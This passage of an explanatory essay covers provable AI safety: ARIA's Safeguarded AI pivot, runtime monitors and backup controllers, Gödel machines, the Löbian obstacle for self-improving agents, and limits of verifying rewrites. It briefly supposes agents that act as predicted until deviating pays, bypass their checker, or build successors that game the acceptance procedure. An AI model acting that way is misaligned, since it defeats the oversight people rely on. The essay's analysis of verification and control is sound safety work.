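In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to use its tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for this training went to the tools instead. ARIA later dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the revised thesis of May 2026 that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme will end in late 2027.

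ARIA still funds research on models of physical systems, including ones that contain neural networks, and existing projects continue. But its first demonstrations will involve software, where the formal model can be much closer to the real system. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and similar infrastructure. The largest programme built on the proposal has therefore moved, for now, towards the kind of proof that Dickson and Omohundro both support. The shift was mainly a response to politics and faster AI progress, so it isn't evidence that the original plan was technically impossible.

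### When the world model is wrong

The main objection to the proposal is that the probability it guarantees is only as reliable as the world model. Suppose the bank in the example really charges twice for 1 payment in 100. If payments are independent, the chance of at least one double charge in 20 payments is about 18 percent instead of 2 percent. The proof is still valid, but people may rely on a figure nine times too low. Dickson's doubts about modelling the world apply fully here, because replacing certainty with probability doesn't supply the missing knowledge of biology or psychology.

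Ammann accepts that, as proofs get easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her programme is therefore developing tools that look for hidden assumptions and unusual cases, to help people examine the specs and assumptions more carefully. It also plans to use a monitor to check whether new observations fit the world model while the system runs. In some systems, a simpler backup controller could take over when they don't. The proof would then cover the main controller, the monitor and the backup together.

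This reply is strong when mistakes are frequent and individually harmless. If a bank handles 2,000 such payments, the model predicts about 2 double charges, and a monitor that counted 20 would soon flag the discrepancy. The reply is much weaker for one family with one agent. Even at the higher rate of 1 percent, there is about an 82 percent chance that 20 payments produce no double charge, so the monitor would probably detect nothing unusual. For a disaster that happens only once, the first observation that contradicts the model may be the disaster itself. A hostile agent could also behave exactly as the model predicts until it has enough to gain by deviating.

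### A machine that rewrites itself after a proof

A proof about a network applies to one set of parameters. If the agent learns, rewrites its code or builds a replacement, people need a new proof about the result.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes an agent that needs such proofs to change its own code. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its complete code and a *utility function*, which scores outcomes. When the search program finds a rewrite and a proof that making it now would lead to a higher expected score than continuing to search, the machine makes the change. The rewrite can replace any part of the machine, including the search program.

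Schmidhuber calls each such change globally optimal because the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite is not worthwhile. The change is optimal according to the machine's own axioms and utility function. If the function rewards spending the family's money, the machine will make only changes that provably help it spend more.

The machine also ignores improvements whose benefit it can't prove from its axioms. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) notes that Schmidhuber acknowledged this. People accept the same loss when they reject a safe design because it lacks a proof. But the improvements the machine ignores include an important kind, building a successor that will act on proofs of its own.

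### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that build improved versions of themselves, which build further versions in turn. They are called tiling agents because the pattern repeats, according to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*. The question is how the first agent can know that its successors will keep its goals.

Suppose a parent agent acts only after finding a proof, in some logic T, that the action is safe. Suppose also that it can build a child that follows the same rule but searches for proofs much faster. Building the child is itself an action, so the parent must first prove in T that everything the child does will be safe. It can't check the child's actions one by one, because a more capable child will find actions that the parent can't foresee.

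Let b be any action and write □P for "T proves P". The parent reasons like this:

1. The child's code allows b only after a proof. So if the child does b, then □(b is safe).
2. The parent wants to conclude that if the child does b, then b is safe.
3. To get there, it needs the principle that if □(b is safe), then b is safe.

The principle in step 3 seems obvious, since it only requires T's proofs to be reliable. But Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if T proves "□P implies P", then T already proves P. It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

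1. Suppose T proves "□P implies P". Add the axiom "P is false" to T, and call the result T′.
2. In T′, P is false, so T′ proves that □P is false too. In other words, T′ proves that T doesn't prove P.
3. If T doesn't prove P, adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. So T′ has proved that T′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must then be inconsistent. Adding "P is false" to T therefore does cause a contradiction, which means that T proves P.

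The parent can therefore prove the principle in step 3 only for actions that T can prove safe without it. If T proved the principle for every statement, it would prove "□False implies False", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove False.

This is the *Löbian obstacle*. It arises even if T is perfectly reliable and the child is safe, but it concerns only proofs the parent hasn't seen. If the child hands over a proof that one payment is safe, the parent can check the proof and approve that payment.

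### Ways round the obstacle

The parent can approve a child that uses T if the parent uses a stronger logic, T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true. But the child can't approve a grandchild that also uses T. Allowing ten generations would require starting with ten such axioms and dropping one each generation, so the agents' logic would weaken as they became more capable.

Another way is to limit the length of the child's proofs. For any fixed limit and any particular action b, T can prove that if b's safety has a proof within the limit, then b is safe. If such a proof exists, T can use it to prove that b is safe. If none exists, T can confirm that by checking the finite list of possible proofs. The list is far too long to check directly, so this removes the impossibility but isn't a practical method. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts only approximate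 trust in a successor over a limited period.

The same work mentions *probabilistic reflection*, which Christiano and others proposed in 2013. The agent assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities, instead of proving them true or false. It can describe its own beliefs to within any chosen margin of error, which avoids the contradiction that exact knowledge would cause. This solves only part of the problem, because a tiny error about every decision may be unacceptable when one decision can be disastrous. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes on a newer approach, finds that an agent's error in predicting its successor's choices adds directly to the error in the final result. The agent can rule out harmful rewrites only if that error shrinks towards zero as it learns.

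People who set a proof requirement can take a simpler approach and check every successor themselves, from outside the chain. They already assume that their proof checker's logic is reliable, so the agent doesn't need to prove it. The agent only has to prove that its child will submit every further design to the same checker. This is a statement about the child's code, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't prevent the proof. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for research on tiling agents, similarly prefers to keep one level of the system fixed and let only the rest become more powerful. The drawback is that no generation can improve the logic or the checker, and somebody has to keep the agents from bypassing the checker.

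### What the 2026 unverifiability theorem assumes

Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* concludes that only systems that have stopped changing can have lasting certificates of safety. Its central theorem about self-modification is narrower. It considers a fixed procedure that turns any program into a successor, and makes four assumptions:

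- Safety depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and a program that never answers counts as unsafe.
- The rewriting procedure always finishes.
- If two programs behave identically, so do their successors.
- The successor of a program that never answers is unsafe, and at least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rewrite leaves its safety status unchanged. This follows from Rice's theorem, which applies because the third assumption makes keeping the same status a property of a program's behaviour, and the fourth ensures that some programs have this property and others don't.

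In the paper's example, a program is safe if it halts on every input. The rewrite keeps the program's response to the input 0 and makes it run forever on every other input. The successor is therefore always unsafe, so its safety status matches the original program's exactly when the original was unsafe. No algorithm can decide whether that is true for every program, so the theorem is correct in this case.

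But the paper also claims that no algorithm can predict the result even for programs already known to be safe. The same example refutes this. There, an algorithm that always answers "the successor will be unsafe" is right about every safe program. Prediction is difficult in the example only because we don't know whether the original program was safe, and a certificate would tell us that.

The third assumption is also unrealistic for many self-improving agents. An agent that reads its own code to make it faster may treat two programs very differently even though they give the same answers. More importantly, the theorem, like Rice's, rules out only a method that works for every program, and a proof requirement doesn't need one. Another of the paper's theorems shows that an unsafe system can pass every check that looks only at behaviour on a limited set of inputs. That theorem doesn't apply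 to a proof checker, which verifies an argument about all inputs.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no procedure that always finishes can accept every rewrite that is an improvement and reject all others. The difficulty comes from rewrites whose behaviour depends on the decision about them. For example, a successor could run a copy of the procedure on its own code, then behave badly if the answer is "accept" and well if it is "reject", so the procedure would either accept a bad successor or miss an improvement. People who want safety can choose to risk missing improvements rather than accept bad rewrites, as a proof requirement does.

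Frequent changes to an agent are a good reason to prefer proofs to tests. Suppose a test wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 dangerous rewrites. After 1,000 independent dangerous proposals, the chance that at least one has passed is 63 percent. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines this problem for gates that classify rewrites as safe or dangerous with some rate of error. Dangerous changes accumulate if the error rate doesn't fall fast enough, and a gate strict enough to prevent this accepts far fewer useful changes than a gate that verifies each one.

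The difficulty with language models is finding anything to verify. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the formal results about preserving goals concern idealised agents and hold only under certain conditions. It adds that a system that changes its own method of improvement may relax its standards for accepting later changes, so people have to recheck earlier guarantees.

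Checking a new version takes time. Gumbau Mezquita shows that if the new version starts work before the check is complete, there is always a period in which nobody knows whether it is safe. Avoiding this means keeping the new version switched off until its proof passes. An agent that adjusts its parameters after every conversation would need a new proof after each one.
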